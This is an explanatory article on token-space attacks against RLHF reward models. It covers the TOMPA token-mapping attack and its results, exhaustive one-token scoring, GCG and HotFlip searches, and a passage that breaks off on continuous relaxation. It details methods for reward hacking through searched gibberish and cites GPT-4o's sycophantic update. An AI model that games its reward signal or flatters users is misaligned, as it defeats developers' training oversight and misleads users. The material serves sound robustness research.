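# Token-space attacks on reward models and their use in testing RLHF regularisers

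## What are reward models and token-space attacks?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, an estimate of how much people would like that response. Developers use reward models to train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm updates the policy to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

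A token-space attack searches for responses that a reward model scores far too highly. It searches over tokens, the numbered chunks of text that language models read and write. The responses it finds do not have to be readable and are usually gibberish. Researchers use these attacks to find out how wrong a reward model can be. More recently, they have also used them to test regularisers, the terms that developers add to RLHF training to limit how far a policy can exploit a faulty score.

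### From comparisons to a score

Reward models learn from comparisons. In the usual method, described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), annotators read a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts for this step when training InstructGPT, which set the early standard for the method. Developers then add a small output layer to a language model that can already follow instructions. This layer turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single score.

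Training fits those scores to the annotators' choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_c$ for the response the annotator chose and $y_r$ for the one the annotator rejected. The predicted probability of that choice is

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

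and training minimises $-\log P$ over the whole set of comparisons. Suppose the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one 1. The predicted probability is then 0.73 and the loss 0.31. Swap the two scores and the probability falls to 0.27 while the loss rises to 1.31, so training pushes the pair back towards the annotator's order.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. A raw score therefore means very little unless you know what else that reward model scores highly. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used each of ten open reward models to score the same huge set of one-token answers to one question. The average score was about −30 for one model and about +17 for another.

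The formula also constrains the scores only for text that annotators compared, which is text that people or language models plausibly write. The trained network still outputs a score for a string unlike anything in that data, even though no annotator has judged anything similar.

### Token numbers and the trip through text

Before a language model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Christian and colleagues report that the vocabulary has about 256,000 entries for Google's Gemma models and about 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3. They found that the entries include whole words and word fragments from many languages, bits of computer code, emoji, different kinds of blank space, and control tokens.

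Each model family numbers its own list of tokens. In the Gemma-based reward model that Christian and colleagues examined, "love" is number 2182 or 12870, depending on whether a space comes before it. In a Llama-based reward model from the same developer, it is 3021 or 31153, and number 2182 is a different piece of text. The word "felicity" is number 218136 in the Gemma list, which is higher than any number in the Llama list.

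So a policy from one family cannot pass its numbers directly to a reward model from another. In the standard setup, the policy's tokenizer first decodes the output numbers into text. The training software combines this text with the prompt in the conversation format that the reward model expects. The reward model's own tokenizer then converts the result into a new sequence of numbers, which the reward model scores.

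The interfaces of training software show this path. verl is an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models, and the documentation for its scoring component, *Reward Loop*, includes an example scoring function that takes the response as a text string. The configuration guide for nano-verl, a derivative of verl, tells users to decode first and then apply the reward model's format when the policy and the reward model use different conversation formats.

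Passing responses through text acts as a weak filter. A tokenizer normally splits a given string in one particular way, so token sequences that no string would produce never reach the reward model by this route. The reward model can still receive nonsense that someone could type.

*Beyond Semantic Manipulation* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA), which leaves out the text step. TOMPA trains a policy by reinforcement learning while a fixed rule converts each of the policy's token numbers into a number in the reward model's vocabulary. The converted sequence almost never means the same thing as the policy's original output.

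The space of possible responses leaves a lot of room for such sequences. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token responses, and real responses run to hundreds of tokens. Readable text makes up a tiny fraction of that space, and the annotators' comparisons cover only part of that fraction.

### What the policy maximises

If training did nothing except maximise the score, the policy would be free to go wherever the reward model happened to be most generous. RLHF therefore usually subtracts a penalty for drift:

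$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from which training started. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far apart the two are:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

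The KL divergence is the average, over responses the trained policy writes, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each response is than it was under the reference policy. A response whose probability rose from 1% to 10% has a log ratio of 2.3. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.23 points of reward each time the policy writes that response. The log ratio of a long response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so the penalty can get very large for a response that the reference policy would hardly ever write.

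A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model and gives it less freedom to increase reward. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, most RLHF implementations use some form of this penalty.

According to Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), the main purpose of KL regularisation is to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. The reward model is most accurate on text similar to its training data, which is the kind of text the reference policy writes. The hope is that a policy that stays close to the reference policy will get mostly correct feedback. As some evidence for this, *Catastrophic Goodhart* cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in which performance on the true objective began to fall once the KL divergence grew too large during training.

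### How GRPO turns scores into updates

The objective leaves open how the training algorithm should use an individual score. TOMPA uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, and the reward model gives them scores $R_1, \dots, R_G$. GRPO then computes an advantage for each one:

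$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. Older algorithms need a second network to estimate the expected score for a prompt, which they use as a baseline, whereas GRPO gets its baseline from the rest of the group.

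If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation (dividing by four) is 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. If the last response instead exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 30, the mean rises to 9 and the standard deviation to 12.1, and the advantages become −0.66, −0.58, −0.49 and +1.73.

The fivefold increase in the top score barely changed its advantage. With four responses and this way of computing the standard deviation, no advantage can exceed the square root of 3, about 1.73. The advantages of the other three responses used to span more than a full point and now lie within 0.17 of each other, so the update mostly reinforces the fourth response and contains almost no information about which of the other three was best.

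Standardising also changes what β means. In the usual form of GRPO, the KL penalty is a separate term in the training loss, so β sets the weight of drift relative to the standardised advantages, not the reward model's raw scores. Standardising therefore limits the effect of an extreme score on any one update, but the effect recurs in every update where the score stands out from its group.

### Readable and unreadable exploits

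Reward hacking happens when a policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward model without getting better at the task. The score that training optimises is called the proxy reward because it only stands in for what developers want. To detect reward hacking, researchers usually compare the proxy reward with a gold reward, a second score not used in training that approximates true quality. According to Lambert, the proxy reward typically keeps rising while true quality peaks and then declines. Lambert considers some of this unavoidable in RLHF because a learned score never exactly matches what people care about.

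Most of the documented cases involve readable text. Policies write overlong answers because reward models tend to score length as though it were quality. Policies also flatter users, and this can persist in released models. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic, and when one user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, it replied that this was "incredibly powerful". Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to support and too little to accuracy.

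Token-space attacks can find nonsense that a reward model scores above a coherent response. Zhang and colleagues attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. For one prompt, which asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, their attack produced a jumble of strings such as "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with punctuation and scraps of several languages. The reward model gave the jumble 43.75 points and GPT-5's story 30.63. Random gibberish averaged −3.42, so the high scores go to particular patterns that had to be found by search, not to nonsense in general.

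The two kinds of exploit probably have different causes. Annotators sometimes prefer longer or more flattering answers, so a reward model can learn those biases from its data. Annotators don't prefer "BrowserAnimationModule" to a story about a dog, so that error is more likely to come from regions where the model had no training data.

Readable and unreadable exploits also differ in how large a KL penalty they incur. Flattery is close to what the reference policy writes anyway, so a policy can drift into it with little penalty. The reference policy would almost never answer a request for a story with a page of code fragments, so gibberish of that sort ought to incur a very large penalty. The KL penalty should therefore work better against unreadable exploits than against readable ones, at least while the text path is in place and the excess reward stays moderate.

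### Where the idea came from

The technique began as an attack on chatbots. In 2023 Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which uses a language model's gradients to choose token swaps and build a string that makes the model comply with a harmful request when added to it. In 2024 Kwa and colleagues used a faster variant on a reward model to see how high its scores could go. In 2025 Christian and colleagues adapted the original method to study what reward models reward. TOMPA followed in 2026 and uses only the reward model's scores, without gradients.

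Kwa and colleagues had already proved that, for some kinds of error in the reward, controlling KL divergence is not enough to get good outcomes. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proposed replacing KL with Rényi divergence, a related measure that weighs large probability ratios more heavily, and tested both penalties against a token-space attack. Both penalise the policy for drifting from the reference model, but if the reward model has a bad enough flaw, the reward for exploiting it may exceed the penalty. It is therefore unclear whether any regulariser can work when the reward model is badly wrong about outputs the policy can reach.

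## How does the token-mapping attack work?

TOMPA is close to an ordinary RLHF training loop with one extra step between the policy and the reward model. The policy writes a normal response, a fixed rule swaps each token for a different one, and the reward model scores the scrambled result. Training makes the policy more likely to write whatever scored well after scrambling. By the end of training, nearly everything the policy writes becomes gibberish after the swap, and the reward model gives that gibberish a very high score.

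*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes the current form of the attack. It revises *Beyond Semantic Manipulation*, adding a second way to scramble the response and a more exact account of how the scrambled response reaches the reward model.

### One round of training

Before training starts, the attacker picks a token mapping $\Phi$ and uses it unchanged for every prompt and update. Each round has six steps.

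1. The policy takes a prompt $x$ and writes a group of $G$ responses. Each response $o_i$ is a list of token numbers in the policy's own vocabulary.
2. The mapping converts every number in the list, giving $\tilde{o}_i = (\Phi(o_{i,1}), \dots, \Phi(o_{i,T}))$.
3. The reward model's tokenizer decodes the new numbers into a string, $y_i$.
4. The training software puts $y_i$ after the original prompt in the reward model's usual conversation format, and the reward model scores the pair.
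5. GRPO standardises the $G$ scores within the group to get an advantage $A_i$ for each response.
6. GRPO updates the policy on $o_i$, the tokens it originally wrote, using those advantages.

Only the response goes through the mapping, so the reward model gets a sensible question followed by junk.

In the paper's first version, step 3 passed the mapped numbers straight to the reward model. In the revision, the reward model's tokenizer first decodes them into text, whereas normal RLHF software would use the policy's tokenizer. Because the exploits TOMPA finds now pass through text, a person could in principle paste any of them into a chat window. Converting to text and back can also change a few tokens. If the mapping puts "lo" next to "ve", for example, the tokenizer may read the pair back as the single token "love".

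The sixth step uses the standard GRPO objective without its KL term. If response $i$ has $T_i$ tokens, GRPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\Big(\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t\le T_i} m_{i,t}\Big), \qquad m_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big), \qquad \rho_{i,t}=\frac{p^{\mathrm{new}}_{i,t}}{p^{\mathrm{old}}_{i,t}}.$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the earlier policy that wrote the response. Clipping removes the incentive to move the first probability far from the second. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if a token in a good response started at 10%, raising its probability above 12% does not increase the objective further.

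Normally GRPO would also subtract β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, but TOMPA sets β to zero. Clipping is then the only restraint left, and it limits each update relative to the one before. Over hundreds of updates the policy can drift as far from its starting point as the scores take it. (The penalty is what Zhang and colleagues, the team behind the Rényi proposal, put back when they reused TOMPA as a test.)

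TOMPA needs only the reward model's scores, so it would also work on a model whose weights are secret, provided the attacker can query it enough times. Adv-RM, an earlier attack that also used reinforcement learning, was limited to readable text and needed other reward models to help identify errors.

### The two mappings

Zhang and colleagues call the first mapping "identity token mapping", a slightly confusing name because the token numbers stay the same but the text changes completely. The policy is Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and the target is a reward model built on Llama. If the policy writes token 5,000 of the Qwen list, the reward model's tokenizer decodes it as token 5,000 of the Llama list, which is an unrelated piece of text.

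The Qwen token list is longer than the Llama list, so some Qwen token numbers have no Llama counterpart. A tokenizer file for a model built on Llama 3.1 8B, posted by the Hugging Face user sequelbox in 2024 (*Upload folder using huggingface_hub*), ends at number 128,255. In a Qwen-style token list from the forum thread *How to understand the special tokens?*, the marker that closes a model's private reasoning is number 151,668. TOMPA clamps any number that is too high to the highest valid one.

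More than 23,000 of the policy's tokens therefore turn into the same Llama token, number 128,255. In sequelbox's file, this token is the last in a long block of reserved placeholders and has no meaning in ordinary text.

The second mapping is a random permutation. The policy is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same tokenizer as the reward model, so keeping the token numbers would change nothing. Zhang and colleagues instead shuffle the vocabulary once, with a fixed random seed, and replace each token with the one the shuffle assigns to it. They leave the special tokens in place, presumably so that the policy can still end a response normally.

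Because a permutation is one-to-one, the policy can still send the reward model any string it could have sent without the mapping, apart from small changes in the conversion through text. The mapping does change how likely each string is. To get "Once upon a time" through the shuffle, the policy would have to write the particular jumble of tokens that the shuffle turns into those words, and a policy that has learned to write fluent text almost never writes that jumble. Its fluent responses all come out as nonsense, so the search starts with nonsense and almost never reaches anything else. Zhang and colleagues write that the mapping extends the search beyond natural language, which is true in the sense that it makes nonsense strings far more likely.

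### An example with six words

Suppose the policy's vocabulary has six words and a reward model from another family has only five tokens. The last column shows a random permutation for a reward model that shares the policy's vocabulary.

| Number | Policy's word | Same number in the other vocabulary | Permutation within the shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | soup | home (4) |
| 2 | dog | } | slept (6) |
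| 3 | ran | null | the (1) |
| 4 | home | très | and (5) |
| 5 | and | (placeholder) | ran (3) |
| 6 | slept | none, so clamped to 5 | dog (2) |

If the policy writes "the dog ran home", its token numbers are 1, 2, 3, 4. Identity mapping passes these numbers unchanged to the reward model, where they stand for "soup } null très". If the policy writes "the dog slept", the token numbers are 1, 2, 6. Clamping changes the 6 to a 5, which is the placeholder, so the response ends in the placeholder.

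Suppose the token mapping is the permutation, and the reward model wrongly gives extra points when "and" occurs more than once. The policy writes four responses to a prompt.

| Policy writes | Reward model receives | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| the dog ran home | home slept the and | −5 | −0.24 |
| the dog slept | home slept dog | −6 | −0.73 |
| dog and dog ran | slept ran slept the | −6 | −0.73 |
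| the dog ran home home | home slept the and and | −1 | +1.70 |

GRPO makes every token in the last response more probable, including "the" and "dog", which had nothing to do with the score. But those words also appear in responses with negative advantages, so their effects tend to cancel out over many groups, whereas the repeated "home" keeps appearing in responses with positive advantages. If more repeats keep raising the score, the policy ends up writing "home home home home", which the reward model receives as "and and and and".

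The training algorithm needs only the scores, not the permutation itself. The permutation has to stay fixed, because otherwise "home" would stop scoring well as soon as it was mapped to a different token.

### How the experiment was set up

The training prompts were 10,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT. For each update, the policy generated eight responses to each of 64 prompts, for a total of 512 scored responses of up to 2,048 tokens each. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attack succeeds with standard GRPO updates at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, so it needs no special optimiser.

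The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They also attacked a sibling built on Qwen, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B.

TOMPA's test used 100 prompts from *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that measures how varied a model's answers are. The benchmark's creators designed these prompts by hand to have many valid answers. Some ask for a random choice ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), some for a fact with many correct options, such as a capital city in Africa, and the rest for creative writing or an opinion. NoveltyBench also has a larger set of prompts taken from WildChat, but TOMPA's test didn't use it, so the attack had to carry over to prompts from a different source.

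The trained policy answered each test prompt eight times, for 800 responses per attack. Zhang and colleagues compared these with one GPT-5 answer per prompt and with random sequences of 2,048 tokens. The attack success rate is the share of the 800 responses that scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

A single GPT-5 answer sets a slightly arbitrary score to beat on prompts like these, because a different riddle or car recommendation might have scored a few points higher or lower. The results aren't close enough for this to matter.

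### Results

These scores are from the Llama-based reward model. The lowest and highest columns show the lowest and highest scores among the eight responses to each prompt, averaged over the 100 prompts.

| Responses | Lowest of eight | Mean | Highest of eight | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reference | – | +17.48 | – | – |
| Random tokens | −4.16 | −3.42 | −2.33 | 0.0% |
| Identity token mapping | +32.16 | +33.64 | +35.01 | 97.6% |
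| Random permutation | +42.78 | +43.78 | +44.54 | 100.0% |

All 800 responses from the permutation attack beat GPT-5, as did all but about 19 of the 800 from the identity attack. The best and worst of eight permutation responses to a prompt differed by less than two points on average, so the high mean doesn't come from a few outliers.

The Bradley–Terry formula turns these gaps into predicted preferences. The permutation attack's mean is 26.3 points above GPT-5's, which, taken literally, implies odds of about 260 billion to one that an annotator would prefer the gibberish. The identity attack is 16.2 points ahead, which implies odds of about 10 million to one. These odds show how far outside its useful range the reward model is operating, but they shouldn't be taken as real forecasts.

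The Qwen-based reward model failed in the same way, scoring the outputs of both mappings substantially higher than GPT-5's answers. Its scores are on a different scale, with GPT-5's answers averaging +8.12. In the paper's first version, the attack's outputs beat GPT-5's answers 98.0% of the time on this model, while random tokens had a strongly negative mean score and almost never beat GPT-5's answers. One gibberish response scored +21.38 on a prompt where GPT-5's answer scored +9.44.

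The permutation attack did about 10 points better than the identity attack against the Llama-based model. The two runs also used different policies, and the permutation came from a single random seed, so this result isn't enough to conclude that permutations are the better mapping.

### What random tokens rule out

In the random-token baseline, the sequences never outscored GPT-5, even though they were as long as the longest attack responses and just as meaningless. This rules out the explanation that the reward model gives high scores to anything strange.

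The random-token baseline is weaker evidence against a related explanation, that the reward model overrates *repetitive* nonsense. The attack's outputs repeat the same fragments many times, which tokens drawn uniformly at random hardly ever do. A fairer comparison would have been a random fragment repeated 2,048 times, or a shuffled copy of a successful attack. If simple repetition scored +30, the attack would still be real, but finding it wouldn't require reinforcement learning.

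A second baseline is the permutation attack before any training, when its output is fluent Llama text with the tokens swapped. Its mean reward was −18.15, so swapping tokens alone doesn't earn a high reward. Training accounts for the entire rise of about 62 points from there to the finished policy's score of +43.78 on the test prompts.

Oddly, −18.15 is also well below the score for random tokens. Differences in length or prompts might explain this. The reward model may also score repeated tokens lower than an even mixture. Scrambled text keeps the uneven word frequencies of real text, so whichever token replaces "the" appears often.

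### How the policy climbs

When every response is nonsense and gets a very low score, the policy might have nothing to learn from, so it isn't obvious that it can improve.

Standardising rewards helps the attack early in training. Suppose four responses score −18.4, −18.2, −18.1 and −17.9. All four are very poor and nearly equal, but subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation of 0.18 turns the scores into advantages of −1.39, −0.28, +0.28 and +1.39. The best of them is therefore reinforced nearly as strongly as a much better response would be. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes the division by standard deviation from its training method because it amplifies noise when rewards are fine-grained. The same amplification is useful in an attack, provided that some of the small differences are real,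 because it gives the search a direction long before any response scores well.

The reward curve for the identity attack on the Llama-based model fits this explanation. The mean reward started at about −17, rose slowly for the first 500 steps, then climbed sharply and passed GPT-5's average before the end of the 1,500-step run. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a shift from exploration to exploitation, in which the policy finds a few token combinations that score well and can then repeat and extend them. At 512 responses per step, the run would have needed roughly 770,000 scores from the reward model. That many scores are easy to get when running the model on one's own machine, but a lot to request through somebody else's service.

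### The jump at full length

Zhang and colleagues also truncated the finished responses at 256-token intervals and scored the pieces without further training. For the identity attack on the Llama-based model, the score rose unevenly with length. Pieces shorter than 1,024 tokens got low or negative scores. The score was still only about +7 at 1,792 tokens, well below GPT-5's average of +17.48, but it was above +30 at the full 2,048 tokens.

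So the last eighth of the response added more than 23 points. Without that ending, the gibberish that outscores GPT-5 at full length would have scored well below it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits a weakness that depends on length. That seems right but incomplete, because two different things could produce the jump. The reward model might go wrong once a repeated pattern passes a certain length, or something specific in the final 256 tokens might cause the jump. Cutting from the end changes both the length and the ending. Cutting the same number of tokens from the beginning would help separate the two explanations, since it would shorten the response but keep its ending.

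The early part also scores badly because training only scored complete responses, so the first 1,792 tokens never had to score well by themselves. A policy trained with a limit of 512 tokens might find other exploits that work at that length, so the truncation test doesn't establish a minimum length for exploits in general.

The reward's jump near the length limit encouraged long responses, and the training objective may have added to this. In the formula above, GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length $T_i$, so each token in a bad response is penalised less if the response is long. Li and colleagues average over all tokens in the group instead, because averaging within each response creates a bias towards longer ones.

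### What the gibberish looks like

The outputs are very repetitive and differ between attacks. For the Qwen-based reward model, the text mixes Chinese phrases and short Arabic words with programming terms such as "assertNotNull". The permutation attack on the Llama-based model produced the jumble of programming terms and punctuation that outscored GPT-5's story about a girl and her dog.

The identity attack on the Llama-based model produces the strangest outputs, which are mostly reserved placeholders with some short, broken fragments in between. Placeholder number 128,255, the one that clamping produces, keeps recurring. One output scored +36.75 on a prompt where GPT-5's answer scored +15.06.

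This is probably not a coincidence. More than 23,000 of the policy's tokens map to that placeholder, so it would have come up constantly from the first step of training. It probably appeared rarely or never in the reward model's own training, which makes a badly wrong score more likely. Some of what this attack found may therefore come from the clamping rule rather than from scrambling tokens in general. The attack as a whole doesn't depend on clamping, though, because the permutation doesn't use it and scored higher.

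### The missing control

TOMPA adds a mapping to standard RLHF and removes the KL penalty, but Zhang and colleagues don't report a control run that only removes the penalty. This control would be easy to set up for the permutation attack, since the policy and the reward model already share a tokenizer. The same policy would train on the same prompts for the same number of steps, with its text going to the reward model unchanged.

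Without that run, nobody can say how much the mapping contributes. An unpenalised policy might end up writing high-scoring gibberish anyway, after first writing long and flattering answers. Or it might stay readable, because it starts from text that already scores fairly well and every small step into nonsense lowers its reward. The second seems more likely over a short run, since the policy would have to get through low-scoring text before it found the high-scoring gibberish. The mapping removes that obstacle by starting the policy past the low-scoring text.

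The nearest published comparison also suggests that the policy does not collapse into gibberish without the mapping. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the policy from the permutation attack, using ordinary GRPO with no mapping, on 10,000 WildChat prompts with eight responses per prompt. With GPT-4o as judge, its win rate rose from 31.9% to 48.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following, and from 7.1% to 61.1% on the creative-writing prompts of the ArenaHard v2.0 benchmark. Its win rates would not have risen if it had collapsed into gibberish, though its answers did become less varied. The number of distinct answers that NoveltyBench counted fell from 5.28 to 2.08.

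This is far from a proper control. Li and colleagues used a different reward model, Athene-RM-8B, which might not have the same flaws as Skywork's. They capped responses at 1,024 tokens, which is half of TOMPA's limit and well below the length at which the identity attack's score rose sharply. They also write their training objective with a KL term, which TOMPA switches off.

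## How else are high-scoring token strings found?

TOMPA has to train a policy before it produces anything useful, whereas most other methods search for a string directly. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), a software toolkit for such searches, groups these methods by what they require from the model under attack. Gradient-based methods use the model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap. Continuous-relaxation methods optimise vectors instead of tokens and convert them back into tokens during or after the search. Score-only methods change strings at random, or combine good ones, and keep whatever scores well.

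A direct search needs no training, but it usually has to start again for each new prompt. A trained attack policy takes far more work to set up, but it can then write a string for a new prompt immediately. TOMPA and Adv-RM, the attack in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), both use trained policies.

### Scoring every one-token answer

The simplest search is to score every possible answer. In their 2025 study, Christian and colleagues took the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as the complete answer. This search needs only the model's scores, and it's the only method here that is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring answer of a given length. Two-token answers would require billions of scores, so the method is limited to one-token answers.

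Nine of the ten models came from the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025 and had between 3 and 27 billion parameters. The tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. Four of the ten were built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3.

A form of "love" scored highest on eight of the ten reward models. "LIFE" scored highest on an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, and "freedom" on a 3-billion-parameter Llama-based model. These are good answers. "Love" was also the most probable first token for four of the five instruction-tuned Gemma chat models that Christian and colleagues checked, so a policy would probably say it anyway.

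One 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model gave its second-highest score to the control token that marks the end of a text, and its top twenty answers also included ".Nullable", ".fromLTRB" and "InterruptedException". None of these plausibly names the greatest thing ever, so they look like one-token token-space exploits.

The lowest-scoring tokens varied more between models. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-based model, they were mostly slurs, profanities and words for violence. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama-based model from the same developer, they were mostly bits of code. That model scored ".assertFalse" lowest, at −11.43, with "homosexuals" just above it at −11.31. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups are overrepresented in the unsafe or rejected responses in preference data, so the reward model learns to give the words themselves low scores.

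A token's score alone may not be a good predictor of its value in a longer string. TOMPA's high-scoring outputs against the Qwen-based reward model contained "assertNotNull", which is closely related to the token that ranked last here. The comparison is only suggestive because the two reward models differ, but it fits the finding that TOMPA's exploits depend on particular long patterns.

All ten score distributions had a longer tail on the high side, with most tokens scoring poorly and a few scoring far better than the rest. The model that ranked "Freedom" first scored it roughly six standard deviations above the average token.

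Changing "greatest" to "best" in the prompt left the rankings nearly the same. Changing it to "worst" mostly moved negative words up, as it should, but a few tokens scored highly for both "best" and "worst". Some were evasions such as "depends" and "impossible", which are defensible answers to either question. Another was "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every stranger has a life as vivid as one's own, which is harder to defend as the worst thing ever.

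### Where the favourites come from

Christian and colleagues found that reward models tended to give higher scores to more common English words. The effect was statistically significant in all ten models for the "best" prompt, eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Annotators weren't asked to reward common words, and the researchers suspect that the effect comes from the underlying language model.

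In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the same ten models on 54 variations of the prompt. On the positive versions, Llama-based models ranked words like "success" and "skills" higher than Gemma-based models did, and words like "love" and "friends" lower. The researchers found the same difference in the word probabilities of the original Llama and Gemma models, before any reward training. They also found it in new reward models that they trained on identical data, where it faded slowly.

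This probably means that strings transfer better between reward models built on the same base. An attacker who can't get gradients from a secret reward model could search on an open one instead, though the resulting strings may not transfer. An open model from a different family would be a poor substitute, at least for short answers where individual words matter most.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

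For longer answers, the search needs a way to guess which strings are worth scoring. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 attack on chatbots, uses the model's gradients to do this.

A reward model turns each token into a vector before doing anything else, and every calculation after that is differentiable. Write the token at position $i$ as a list $e_i$ with one entry per vocabulary item, all zeros except for a 1 at the current token $y_i$. The gradient

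$$g_i = \frac{\partial\, r(x,y)}{\partial e_i}$$

then has an entry $g_{i,v}$ for every token $v$ that could go in that position. Replacing $y_i$ with $v$ should change the score by about $g_{i,v} - g_{i,y_i}$. Adapted to rewards, one step of the search goes like this:

1. **Gradient.** One backward pass through the reward model estimates the effect of every possible single-token swap. For a 20-token answer and Gemma's vocabulary, that is about 5 million estimates.
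2. **Shortlist.** The search keeps the most promising tokens for each position and draws a batch of candidate answers from them, each one swap away from the current answer.
3. **Exact scoring.** The reward model scores every candidate in the batch.
4. **Swap.** The best candidate becomes the current answer, and the next step starts from there.

The third step, exact scoring, matters because the gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but a swap replaces the whole token. Suppose the current answer is "x x x" and the gradient predicts a gain of 7 points from putting "LOVE" second and 5 points from putting "\*\*" first. If the real gains are 2 and 4, the search chooses "\*\*", whereas without exact scoring it would have chosen "LOVE".

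Christian and colleagues replaced the chatbot attack's objective with a squared-error loss on the reward, so that the search could target very high or very low scores. The algorithm only swaps tokens, so the length of an answer never changes. It tended to get stuck in loops on answers of two to five tokens, so the researchers borrowed fixes from a variant called Faster-GCG.

They ran this search on only one of the ten models, a Gemma-based model with 2 billion parameters. For "greatest thing", the search turned "x x x" into "\*\* LIFE.", which scored +9.45, roughly double the best single token's score. The asterisks are formatting marks for bold text.

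The search for longer answers dropped "in one word" from the prompt, leaving "What is the best thing ever?" Starting from a row of x's, it produced a string that ended "imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" and scored +9.68. This is only slightly higher than the three-token result, although the prompts aren't quite the same. The "worst thing" version of the search produced a string ending "This famous response WINS!", which scored +7.52. Searches for low scores produced code fragments. One started from a list of the model's highest-scoring words, including "LOVE" and "felicity", and reached −16.25.

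The high-scoring strings are ungrammatical but, unlike TOMPA's output, recognisably about the question. TOMPA attacked larger and newer reward models with much longer responses, so the difference could come from the models, the response lengths or the search method. Christian and colleagues also list no score for a well-written answer, so their results don't show that these strings score higher than good writing.

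### A stricter test of success

GCG belongs to a family of gradient-guided attacks. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, used an earlier member, HotFlip, against reward models. They started from a response that annotators had rejected and swapped tokens until the reward model scored it above the response annotators had chosen. The attack therefore succeeds only when the reward model ranks the wrong response first, a comparison missing from the optimal-token searches.

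Tamber and colleagues' search keeps 16 versions of the response at a time and scores 16 variations of each for up to 512 rounds, or about 131,000 scores for a single response. They found that a smaller budget could make reward models look more robust than they were, so an attack that fails after a short search may not show that a model is robust.

They ran the same search with edits that need no gradients. Some edits were crude, such as misspellings and duplicated words. Others were replacements that a second language model proposed to fit the context, which leaves the text looking more natural.

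### Optimising vectors and forcing them towards tokens

Continuous relaxation avoids jumps between discrete tokens for most of the search. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) applied it to process reward models, which score each step of a piece of reasoning and sometimes the final answer too. The targets were Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

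The attack starts with flawed solutions to eight problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students. It then searches for one sequence of extra tokens that raises their average reward.

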